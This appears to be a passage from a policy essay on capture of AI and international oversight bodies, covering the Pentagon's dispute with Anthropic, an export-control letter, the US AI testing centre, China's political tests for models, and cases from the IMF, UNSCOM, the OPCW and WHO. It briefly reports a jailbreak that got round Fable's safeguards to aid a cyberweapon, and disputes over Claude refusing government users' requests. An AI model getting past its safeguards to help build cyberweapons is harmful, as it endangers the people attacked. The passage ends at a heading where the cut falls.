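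Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to answer before they acted. Anthropic learned the factual basis for the label only by suing. The officials' own conduct also counted against them. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Government agencies later worked with Anthropic on Mythos, a model it introduced in April for defensive cybersecurity. When Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its suppliers but found that Trump and Hegseth had gone far beyond that. Anthropic estimated that the measures together would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

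Michael responded that Anthropic was still a designated risk for the Pentagon and its contractors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. He had a legal basis for this despite the judge's ruling, because the label under the other law was still before the Washington court, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* noted.

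On 25 September the appeals court upheld the Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reasoned that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In the majority's view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon thought essential, not because the company supported AI regulation. The majority also thought Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

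The two courts disagreed partly because they applied different laws to different acts. The 2010 law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", whereas the 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person". Lin was also judging the ban on all commercial dealings, which was much broader than the exclusion from military supply. The judges disagreed about the facts too. Lin found that the two restrictions existed only in the contract and that the Pentagon's version of Claude had no mechanism for enforcing them. Lin also found that the one episode of refusals the government kept citing involved a civilian health agency using the ordinary commercial version.

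At the hearing in May, Judge Katsas stressed that the model was unpredictable, and Judge Rao called it a "fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). Every large AI model is unpredictable and opaque, so if opacity together with official distrust is enough, the Pentagon could apply the supply-risk label to any AI supplier it falls out with. CCIA, a computer industry association, warned contractors of the uncertainty this creates in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) objects that the judges relied on a dictionary to define key terms when Congress's own words pointed to a narrower threat.

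Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in mid-November. Its docket shows more than a dozen outside briefs supporting Anthropic and one supporting the Pentagon, so many of the people who commented on the case had already taken a side.

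Of the three cases, this one has the strongest evidence of political punishment, because the president and the secretary stated their grievances publicly and a judge examined the record. It is not a clear example of capture, because the Pentagon was a customer with a security power, not an AI regulator, and could reasonably have refused to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms. The order to the rest of the government and to private contractors is much harder to defend as a safety measure. The definition of capture also requires lasting misuse, and whether this misuse lasts depends on the appeals.

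### The letter that took two models offline

On 12 June, while both lawsuits were pending, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Claude Mythos 5 and a toned-down consumer version, Claude Fable 5. The letter ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals anywhere, including its own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, pointed out that the government had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

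Export controls were probably the fastest tool Commerce had. President Trump's executive order on frontier AI had set up voluntary testing and disclaimed any licensing regime. Under the export rules, however, officials can tell a company by confidential letter, without consulting the public, that a particular export now needs a licence. They had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The rules also treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country.

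Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the legal basis strained. Commerce had cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries including Russia and China, but the ban covered all foreign nationals worldwide, and the letter contained no explanation of which military intelligence uses the models served. Commerce had also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technology.

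Neither provision settles whether a user who gets an answer from Fable has received an export. The user never obtains the weights, and Commerce has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Commerce's best argument is probably that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation that Anthropic has often warned about. But the rules already exclude the machine-readable form of ordinary software from this kind of export, even though engineers can, with effort, reconstruct the original program from it. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law did so. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

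Rozenshtein summarises the government's account, as given by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. A partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could make a cyberweapon work. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. In Sacks's account, export control was a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

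Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a handful of minor software vulnerabilities. The government knew about these before the release, and other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Other explanations circulated. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without the White House's permission.

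Amodei had asked for protection against political favouritism days before the letter arrived. By mid-July Fable was available again, after private talks between Anthropic and the White House. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) reported that it came back with new guardrails that passed requests to weaker models more often. The public still didn't know what had made the model too dangerous in June or safe enough in July. Londoño writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes AI licensing, but argued that this was in some ways worse than formal licensing, under which officials must give reasons and a company can appeal.

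Some evidence suggests the order was meant as punishment. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities, and Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic. The order was also poorly suited to the danger, because an American criminal could lawfully have kept using the jailbreak while some of the foreign researchers who might have fixed it lost access.

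Other evidence favours a real safety concern. If the warning did come from Amazon, it came from a major investor in Anthropic that stood to lose money if the models went offline. OpenAI delayed ChatGPT-5.6 after a reported White House request, so Anthropic was not the only company under pressure. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, observed that Anthropic had also described an earlier Mythos model as too dangerous for general release. EFF had supported Anthropic in court and called the Pentagon's label retaliation, but it left open whether the export order was another punishment or a misguided security measure. Rozenshtein, who had also filed a brief for Anthropic, thought the legal theory at least plausible on its face.

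Officials made this decision badly whatever their motive, and the public evidence doesn't settle what the motive was. The most useful missing evidence is the jailbreak and the results of trying it on GPT-5.5. If officials knew that a competitor's model was just as vulnerable and took no action against it, safety would be a poor explanation for the letter.

### The testing centre and the unpublished framework

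A government can also influence oversight by controlling the people who test AI models. The Commerce Department's testing centre began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then in 2026 renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, focusing on cybersecurity, biological and chemical dangers.

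In April 2026 the centre's director lost the job within days of starting. The successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Since then the head of the centre's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has also been its acting director. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British equivalent receives. These details come from an Associated Press report that ABC News (2026) carried on 8 November as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

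The White House completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished. Until a framework is published, outsiders can't tell whether officials have applied it equally or waived it for a favoured company.

Two former officials, who asked not to be named, told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This fits an earlier report by the news site The Information, which Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed on 12 October, that three senior officials would move to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help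 manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time the April director left. A White House official told The Information that the officials were moving because of poor coordination with Commerce.

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Defenders thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A president supervising staff in an executive department is not improper in itself, and somebody has to turn test results into decisions. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give it more support, which doesn't suggest that the industry wants to deprive the centre of resources.

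Nobody has shown that the White House changed or suppressed a finding, so there is too little evidence to call this capture. Neglect explains the small budget and empty director's office at least as well, since a government that wanted to use the centre against its opponents would probably have funded it better. Suppressing a report takes little effort, though, and when the centre publishes no reports, outsiders would find it very hard to notice. Congress could learn a good deal by asking for a list of completed tests with their dates and comparing it with the decisions that followed.

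The centre's official duties create a further conflict of interest. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as the industry's main point of contact in government, and lists among its tasks guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 largely because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Even if the White House never interfered, the centre could find it awkward to publish bad news about an industry it defends abroad.

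### China's open political test

China writes political control into its AI rules. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require companies that offer generative AI to the public to uphold "core socialist values". Their models must not produce content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system or harms the country's image. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. The measures do not cover models that a company or university develops and uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

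China's cybersecurity standards committee turned these principles into a test in 2024. It listed 31 kinds of risk, beginning with content that violates socialist values, and told developers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. At least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000 answers had to be acceptable. A model also had to refuse at least 95 per cent of a list of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of another list, which included questions about China's political system and history. It therefore could not pass by refusing every political question. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

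Under the definition used here, this is not capture, because the regulator is pursuing one of its stated purposes. The mandate itself can be dangerous, which people who worry only about officials betraying it could miss. A Chinese developer at least knows before launch that politics is part of the test, and roughly what score it needs, which is more than Anthropic knew in June 2026. But the categories are broad, and China's courts answer to the Communist Party. A company in Anthropic's position could not expect a Chinese judge to rule that the head of state had punished it unlawfully, and it could not safely campaign against the decision in public.

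The United States has adopted a much milder political condition. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truthfulness and "ideological neutrality", and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to exclude. Companies remain free to sell other models to everyone else. An authority that can block releases could extend such a condition to all models offered to the public if officials classed political bias as a safety risk. Londoño argues that the risk of retaliation is especially high with AI because people use it to express themselves. American courts would probably strike down an open rule imposing such a condition as a restriction on speech. They might find it harder to deal with an unexplained refusal on national security grounds, over which the judges in Anthropic's two cases have already disagreed.

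## How do powerful states steer international organisations?

A national agency answers to one government, and Anthropic's experience in 2026 showed how much power that gives the government. Supporters of a joint AI authority hope that the many governments it answers to would restrain one another. The record of existing international organisations only partly supports that hope. Powerful states often get what they want from these bodies without winning a vote or breaking a rule, and less powerful states have also found ways to misuse them.

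### The levers

Governments have six main ways to influence an organisation they belong to.

- They can withhold money. When UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, admitted Palestine as a member in 2011, US law required Washington to stop paying its dues, and the agency lost about 22 per cent of its budget.
- They can choose its leaders. By custom an American runs the World Bank, which lends to poorer countries for development, and a European runs the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble.
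- They can lend it staff, a practice called secondment. A seconded expert costs the organisation little but may depend on the home government for the next promotion.
- They can keep its staff out of their territory. Inspectors and investigators need the host's consent, which is one reason for the dispute over how the World Health Organization treated China in early 2020.
- They can threaten to leave, which works best for a country that the others can't easily replace.
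- They can use informal influence, such as a call to the organisation's head before a proposal reaches a vote.

### Influence outside the voting rules

The United States has only about 17 per cent of the votes in the IMF, yet the political scientist Randall Stone says in *Controlling Institutions* (2011) that it can control the organisation. His explanation begins with how easily a country can leave. A country with good alternatives can't credibly promise to obey a rule that badly hurts it, because everyone knows it could leave. Weaker countries can, because they would lose more by leaving.

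Stone (2013) argues in *Informal governance in international organizations* that the leading state and weaker members strike an unwritten bargain. Weaker members get more votes than their strength alone would give them, and the formal rules govern ordinary business. When an issue matters intensely to the leading state, the others let it take temporary control. Bad publicity has to deter the leading state enough to keep such exceptions rare, but not so much that it loses interest in the organisation. Weaker members will stay only while membership as a whole is better for them than leaving.

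The IMF's structure makes exceptions easy. Its board usually works by consensus, its managers decide what to propose, and its headquarters are in Washington. Managers can therefore drop a proposal that the US Treasury dislikes, or soften it, before the board sees it. Stone calls this a back channel, and thinks the IMF has favoured American preferences so much that it has lost much of its legitimacy in the developing world. He expects judges to resist pressure better than executives, because judges must justify their decisions with legal reasoning and the parties are not supposed to approach them privately.

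Temporary control doesn't fit neatly with the definition of capture as a lasting diversion of powers. A single loan made to please Washington is an exception, but a standing expectation that Washington will get such loans when it cares enough is much closer to capture. Members who knowingly accept this bargain might still call it a concession needed to keep the United States in.

### Money and Security Council votes

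Researchers can look for favours in records of aid and loans. The UN Security Council has five permanent members, which can veto resolutions, and ten temporary ones, which serve for two years and can't stand for immediate re-election. A resolution needs nine votes, so a government that wants the Council to authorise sanctions or a war must win over some of the temporary members.

Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the aid each developing country received during its term on the Security Council with the aid it received in other years. They allowed for worldwide changes from year to year and for regional trends. US aid, measured from 1946 to 2001, was 59 per cent higher during a term, or about $16 million a year more for a typical country. UN development aid, measured from 1960 to 2001, was 8 per cent higher, or about $1 million a year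 more for such a country, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Kuziemko and Werker sorted the years into three groups by how many New York Times articles mentioned the Security Council. Members received almost no extra aid in the years with the fewest articles, but in the years with the most, their US aid rose by nearly 170 per cent and their UN aid by 53 per cent. Neither increase looks like the result of chance. The UN money came mainly through UNICEF, the children's agency, which had had only American directors since 1947.

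Temporary membership of the UN Security Council is also linked to World Bank and IMF lending. *Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2009) used data on 157 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that temporary members received more World Bank projects, but not larger loans. *Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland, 2008) studied 197 countries from 1951 to 2004. It found that temporary members were more likely to take part in an IMF programme, and found some evidence that the IMF set them fewer conditions.

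None of these studies checked how the members voted. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, collected the votes on 2,530 Council decisions between 1946 and 2015. Temporary members that sided with the United States on every vote in a year received about 42 per cent more US aid, 51 per cent more in IMF loans and 51 per cent more in World Bank loans. Members that disagreed even once received no significant increase. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant for US aid and IMF loans but not for World Bank loans.

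The same study suggests why a powerful state would pay through an international organisation instead of directly. The United States tended to reward friendly countries with its own aid and less friendly ones through the IMF and the World Bank, where American voters were less likely to notice. Ecuador had a president critical of Washington when it joined the Council in 1991. US aid to Ecuador fell, but World Bank commitments rose from $45 million in 1989 to $173 million in 1991. Ecuador abstained on two resolutions about Iraq and supported the American position on twelve others. *Dirty Work and the Domestic Politics of Aid* (Foncillas, Kersting and Kilby, 2026) found that the extra World Bank lending to non-allies appeared only when the US government was divided, which is when a president would have most reason to avoid asking Congress.

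This makes a good case that the seat itself brings money. US aid rose in the year of a country's election and fell back almost as soon as its term ended, whereas a country that had permanently gained influence would have kept the increase. Governments also plan their campaigns for a seat years ahead, so they can't time their membership to coincide with a war. *Foreign aid funnel?* reports a further check that shuffled the dates of membership to see how often made-up terms would produce links as strong as the real ones. The earlier findings largely held up.

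The evidence that money changed votes is much weaker. Nobody can observe how a country would have voted without the money, and sponsors usually know members' views before they put a resolution forward. Countries also choose how to vote, so a government may have both voted with Washington and borrowed more because it was already moving closer to Washington. Dreher and colleagues allowed for each country's voting record in the UN General Assembly but acknowledge that they can't rule out such hidden causes. Some of the UNICEF money may also have been American contributions that the United States was entitled to earmark. Favouritism can also decline. One study that Stone discusses found that the World Bank became less generous to countries on its own board after it reformed its procedures.

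These organisations distribute money, whereas an inspectorate would grant permissions and make accusations. No comparable statistics exist for inspections, so the evidence has to come from individual cases.

### The dismissal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that countries destroy their chemical weapons and don't make new ones. In 2000 its members gave him a second four-year term by acclamation. On 21 March 2002 the United States, a major contributor to the budget, asked the OPCW's Executive Council to call for his resignation, alleging poor financial management, lack of transparency and damage to staff morale. Seventeen members voted in favour, five voted against and 18 abstained. The motion failed because it needed the support of two-thirds of the whole Council.

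The United States then called for a special session of all the member states, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Dismissal there required only two-thirds of the states voting yes or no, a rule under which the Council's 17 to 5 vote would also have passed. States that wanted to stay out of the quarrel could therefore help block the motion in the Council by abstaining, but not in the special session.

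Bustani appealed to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. In July 2003 it ruled in *Judgment No. 2232* that his dismissal was unlawful. The judges found that the member states had acted at the "insistent request" of the United States and had given extremely vague reasons. They reasoned that an organisation's officials would be vulnerable to political pressure if its members could remove its head whenever they liked. They said grave misconduct might justify early dismissal, but only after a fair hearing before an independent body. The judges awarded Bustani, who had not asked for his job back, his lost salary up to May 2005 and €50,000 in damages.

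Bustani also told the tribunal that the United States had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The judges did not need to rule on that or on the motive. Bustani has since said that Washington wanted him removed because he was trying to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty. Inspections under the treaty could have weakened the case for the 2003 invasion. US officials maintained that they objected to his management.

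### Spies among the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM depended on governments for most of its experts and much of its equipment, including American U-2 spy planes. The inspectors needed intelligence because Iraq was hiding things, and UNSCOM's leaders knowingly accepted American, British and Israeli help in eavesdropping on Iraqi units they suspected of moving evidence.

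In March 1999 the Washington Post reported, citing American sources, that the United States had spied on Iraq through UNSCOM for nearly three years without telling the commission. US agents working as UN technicians had reportedly hidden devices in the commission's remote monitoring equipment to intercept Iraqi military communications. The United States could place its own people there because UNSCOM had few technicians of its own, and their UN status gave them access to sites that American agents could not otherwise have entered.

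Iraq had been accusing the inspectors of espionage for years and had expelled the Americans among them in 1997. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British forces bombed Iraq for obstructing them, and Iraq didn't let inspectors back for almost four years. Iraq had its own reasons to keep them out, so the spying doesn't fully explain the breakdown. But the reports of spying made UNSCOM much harder to defend, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with a commission that employed its inspectors directly. Hans Blix, who led the new commission, accepted intelligence from governments but insisted on giving none in return. The United States had lost its best source of information on Iraq's weapons, and in 2002 its intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq still had stockpiles.

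### China's score in "Doing Business"

*Doing Business* was an annual World Bank report that ranked about 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments advertised their rankings to investors and lobbied to improve them. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale investigated the report for the bank's board and found that staff had altered the data for several countries.

The best-known change was to the edition published in October 2017, in which China was about to fall from 78th place to 85th. Chinese officials had complained about the country's ranking, and the bank's leaders were asking member governments, including China, for a large increase in the bank's capital. WilmerHale described pressure from aides to the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva. Staff considered adding Hong Kong's figures to China's but instead changed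 some of the answers about Chinese law and procedure, and China stayed 78th.

On this account, the bank's managers knew what China wanted and had a reason to please it, so Beijing didn't have to order anything. Georgieva, who was head of the IMF by the time of the investigation, disputed the findings, and the IMF's board judged that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly. The World Bank stopped publishing *Doing Business* on the day the findings came out.

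### Interpol's wanted notices

Less powerful countries can also misuse an international body. Interpol, which passes information between the police forces of 196 countries, can issue a red notice at a member's request. The notice asks police everywhere to find a person and, where their law permits, hold them for extradition. Interpol's constitution bans it from political cases, but its staff must judge thousands of requests a year largely on what the requesting police tell them. Critics accuse governments including Russia, China and Turkey of using the system to pursue exiles.

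Interpol tightened its procedures between 2015 and 2017. It adopted a policy against issuing notices for refugees when the request came from the country they had fled. A special team began checking requests before Interpol published the notices, and an independent commission gained the power to order improper notices deleted.

Interpol's checks have missed some improper requests. In November 2018 Thai police arrested Hakeem al-Araibi, a Bahraini footballer with refugee status in Australia, on a red notice requested by Bahrain. Interpol cancelled the notice within days, but Thailand held him until February 2019. Governments can also use Interpol's database of lost and stolen documents against their critics. After the failed coup of 2016, Turkey entered many critics' cancelled passports in the database, which can leave travellers stranded at a border even if there is no red notice against them.

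### Iran's accusations against the nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. On 12 June 2025 its 35-member board declared Iran in breach of its obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iranian officials said the agency's reporting had prepared the way for the attacks. They accused its head, Rafael Grossi, of bias, and the agency of passing secrets to Israel. Grossi rejected the charges and said his inspectors had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb.

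Nobody has published convincing evidence that the agency leaked targeting information, but Iranians had some grounds for suspicion. The IAEA may use intelligence that member states give it, and some of its questions about undeclared sites drew on documents that Israeli agents had taken from Tehran in 2018. The history of UNSCOM also made the charge easier to believe.

Iran's parliament voted to suspend cooperation, the president signed the law on 2 July, and the agency withdrew its remaining inspectors two days later. A few returned to the Bushehr power station in August. A wider agreement in September collapsed within months, after the UN reimposed sanctions. By the end of 2025 the agency still couldn't verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Iran may have wanted the inspectors out anyway, to hide whatever had survived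 the bombing. In that situation an honest agency is no better protected than a captured one, because a government that wants to end inspections needs only an accusation that its own public will believe.

### The same levers in an AI inspectorate

Most AI proposals would give someone similar means of influence. The Director-General in MIRI's draft would have the same renewable term as Bustani had. Either the United States or China could refuse to renew it, so a Director-General who wanted a second term would have reason to avoid annoying either country from the start.

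Under that draft, Washington and Beijing would see everything the inspectors learned, so part of what the United States did secretly in Iraq would become routine. Other member states could make the same complaint as Iraq, but could not call this access a breach of the rules. Monitoring equipment in a data centre could also expose more than a camera at a missile factory, since the same chips may serve banks, hospitals and armies. Few countries could build such equipment, and one that did could secretly give itself access through it, as the US agents reportedly did.

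Forethought's project would need somebody to decide which countries are "in good standing", and certification schemes would need somebody to grade national regulators. A bad grade would hurt a country far more than falling seven places in *Doing Business*, and the graders might depend on that country for money or chips. Governments could also abuse any system for reporting suspected violations, as some have abused Interpol's notices. If an accusation were enough to freeze a chip shipment, a country could delay a rival by months before anyone checked whether the accusation was true.

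The threat to leave would probably favour the United States and China, which could carry on developing AI alone, so Stone would expect them to win informal privileges. But the smaller states that the chip industry depends on, such as the Netherlands, would have more bargaining power than they have in the IMF.

Losing access would do more damage to AI inspection than to nuclear inspection, because forbidden work can go much faster in AI. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips would need little more than a day to exceed the size above which MIRI's draft bans training runs. A government that expelled inspectors over an alleged spy could finish such a run before the authority's council had agreed on a reply.

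## Did the World Health Organization defer to China in early 2020?

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, deferred to China in public. Throughout January 2020 it praised China's openness about the COVID-19 outbreak, while WHO officials complained in private that China was holding back data. President Trump accused the agency of colluding with China and moved to withdraw the United States from it in 2020. President Biden reversed that decision, and Trump moved to withdraw again in 2025. The reason for the praise is harder to establish. The WHO might have praised China because China controlled it, or because it needed China's data and had no means of demanding it.

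Under the 2005 International Health Regulations, which applied in 2020, a government had to report an event to WHO within 24 hours of judging that it might become an international emergency. It also had to answer WHO's enquiries about outbreaks. WHO could not enter a country without permission or punish one that broke the rules.

### From the first notice to the emergency

*COVID-19* (2021), by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, contains a detailed chronology. WHO's member states asked for the panel's inquiry in May 2020, and Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, ran it.

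On 30 December 2019 Wuhan's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown origin, and a Chinese business website reported one of them the next morning. The panel found that the news reached WHO by three routes on 31 December. WHO's monitoring software picked up a machine translation of the website's report, Taiwan's disease control agency emailed WHO to ask for information, and WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from Wuhan describing 27 cases. None of these was a direct notification from the Chinese government.

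WHO asked China for details on 1 January and formally requested verification on 3 January, when Chinese officials briefed it on 44 cases. WHO alerted all governments on 5 January.

By that date three Chinese government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome, which other countries needed to develop tests. China's National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without its approval. A team in Shanghai published a genome anyway on 11 January, and the government laboratories released theirs the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times article *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020).

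On 12 January 2020, WHO said it was "reassured" by the quality of China's investigation and reported no clear evidence of spread between people (WHO, *COVID-19*, 2020). Two days later it repeated the claim about spread in a tweet, attributing it to preliminary Chinese investigations. Critics seized on the tweet that March (Givas, *WHO haunted by January tweet saying China found no human transmission*, 2020).

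WHO's own experts were less sure. On the day of the tweet, Maria Van Kerkhove, acting head of its emerging diseases unit, told reporters that limited spread within families was possible, though she also said it was "very clear" that there was no sustained spread (China Daily, 2020). KFF's *WHO Warns Of ‘Limited’ Human-To-Human Transmission Of New Coronavirus In China* summarises a Reuters report that WHO was warning hospitals at the same time.

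Chinese leaders were also more worried than they admitted. Kang (2021), in the Associated Press (AP) collection *China Confronts COVID-19*, recounts that in mid-January top officials privately concluded that they probably faced a pandemic. They ordered preparations but played down the danger for six more days. On 20 January Chinese experts confirmed on national television that the virus was spreading between people and had infected health workers. WHO staff first visited Wuhan the same day.

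WHO's Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts, met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to recommend declaring an international emergency. China had by then reported 557 confirmed cases and 17 deaths. WHO (2020) said that several members thought a declaration was premature, partly because the rules allowed no level of alert short of an emergency. The committee suggested creating an intermediate level. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the Director-General, made the final decision and did not declare an emergency. Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January.

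Tedros flew to Beijing on 27 January and met President Xi Jinping the next day. China agreed to receive a team of international experts, and Tedros publicly thanked its leaders for their transparency (United Nations in China, *WHO, China Leaders Discuss Next Steps in Battle against Coronavirus Outbreak*). The committee met again on 30 January. By then China had 7,711 confirmed cases and 18 other countries had 83 in total. This time the members agreed, and Tedros declared the emergency. In the same speech he said that China was setting "a new standard for outbreak response" and that WHO opposed restrictions on travel and trade (UNifeed, *WHO / Coronavirus International Emergency*, 2020).

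### Taiwan's email

In April 2020 the US government accused WHO of withholding a warning from Taiwan that the virus was spreading between people. Taiwan then released the email it had sent on 31 December. The email, printed by The Hindu, mentioned at least seven cases of atypical pneumonia in Wuhan, said that local officials believed the disease was not SARS and that the patients were in isolation, and asked WHO to share what it knew. It did not mention spread between people.

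Taiwan CDC's *The facts regarding Taiwan's email to alert WHO to possible danger* (2020) argues that a public health professional would have understood the email's hint. Doctors isolate patients whom they think might be infectious, and in China "atypical pneumonia" is a common name for SARS, the coronavirus disease that killed 774 people in 2002 and 2003. Taiwan began screening passengers from Wuhan the day it sent the email. WHO replied only that it had forwarded the message to expert colleagues.

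Taiwan's reading of its email is reasonable, but an email that hints at a danger and asks a question is weak evidence that WHO suppressed a warning. WHO also had the same news from two other sources. Tedros overstated the opposing case when he said the first report had come "from China itself" (quoted by Third World Network). The panel's chronology shows only that WHO staff noticed a local bulletin.

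Taiwan's exclusion from WHO is better evidence of Chinese influence than the handling of the email. Beijing claims the island and objects to its membership. Taiwan attended the annual World Health Assembly as an observer from 2009 to 2016, when its government was on better terms with Beijing, and the invitations stopped after a less friendly party took office. WHO officials correctly say that the Assembly of member states decides membership. But the exclusion leaves a government that watches Chinese outbreaks closely without a vote in the body that governs WHO.

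### What officials said in private

The AP obtained recordings of WHO's internal meetings from January 2020 and reported on them on 2 June. FOX 13 Seattle's *China delayed releasing coronavirus info, frustrating WHO* (2020) reproduces that report at length. In the week of 6 January, Van Kerkhove told colleagues that they had "very minimal information", too little to plan properly. Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, said Chinese officials were giving WHO news 15 minutes before it appeared on state television. After the virus's genome was published, China took at least two more weeks to give WHO detailed patient data.

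Michael Ryan, WHO's head of emergencies, wanted to press China harder. He said that SARS had begun with the same endless requests for updates and that WHO had barely survived the criticism that followed. He also complained that this would not have happened in Congo, where WHO had recently fought Ebola. Congo's government had needed WHO's help, but China had its own laboratories and money, so WHO had much less leverage over it.

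The AP concluded that WHO had praised China in the hope of getting more data, not colluded with it. WHO staff feared losing access and getting Chinese scientists into trouble. Capture is especially hard to reconcile with Galea's response when China wanted to approve information before WHO passed it to other countries. He said WHO could not allow this because of its duty to those countries.

The AP withheld the recordings to protect its sources, so WHO officials declined to comment on them. Whoever leaked them may have picked the meetings in which WHO's staff looked best. China's foreign ministry called the report totally untrue. Still, the complaints fit the known dates of China's data releases, and staff who were quietly serving Beijing would have had little reason to make them.

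### What the Independent Panel concluded

The Independent Panel found that WHO spread the first alert quickly but was too cautious in interpreting it. The outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, eight days before Tedros declared one. WHO had warned that the virus might be spreading between people, but it could have told governments to assume that it was. The panel thought this should be the starting assumption for a new respiratory virus until evidence shows otherwise.

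Chinese data suggest that the outbreak grew by a factor of 100 to 200 between 2 and 30 January, doubling about every four days. At that average rate, it would have grown roughly fourfold in the eight days before the declaration. But an earlier declaration might not have helped much, because most governments did little after the actual one. The panel called February 2020 a lost month and blamed governments for choosing to wait and see.

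The panel also blamed the 2005 regulations, which required confidential, step-by-step checking of reports that had already reached the public online, and put more emphasis on preventing needless travel bans than on prompting action. Member states had been reluctant to let WHO investigate or publish on its own authority. The panel recommended that WHO should be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval, and to reach outbreak sites at short notice, with standing visas for its experts. It also recommended that future Directors-General serve a single seven-year term, so that none would need to seek votes for a second.

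The panel did not mention capture, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. The panel said that it did not intend to assign blame, Tedros had chosen its two leaders, and its members included Zhong Nanshan, the Chinese doctor who announced on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. Because the panel had these reasons to be lenient, its criticisms of WHO carry more weight.

### Capture, dependence or weak powers

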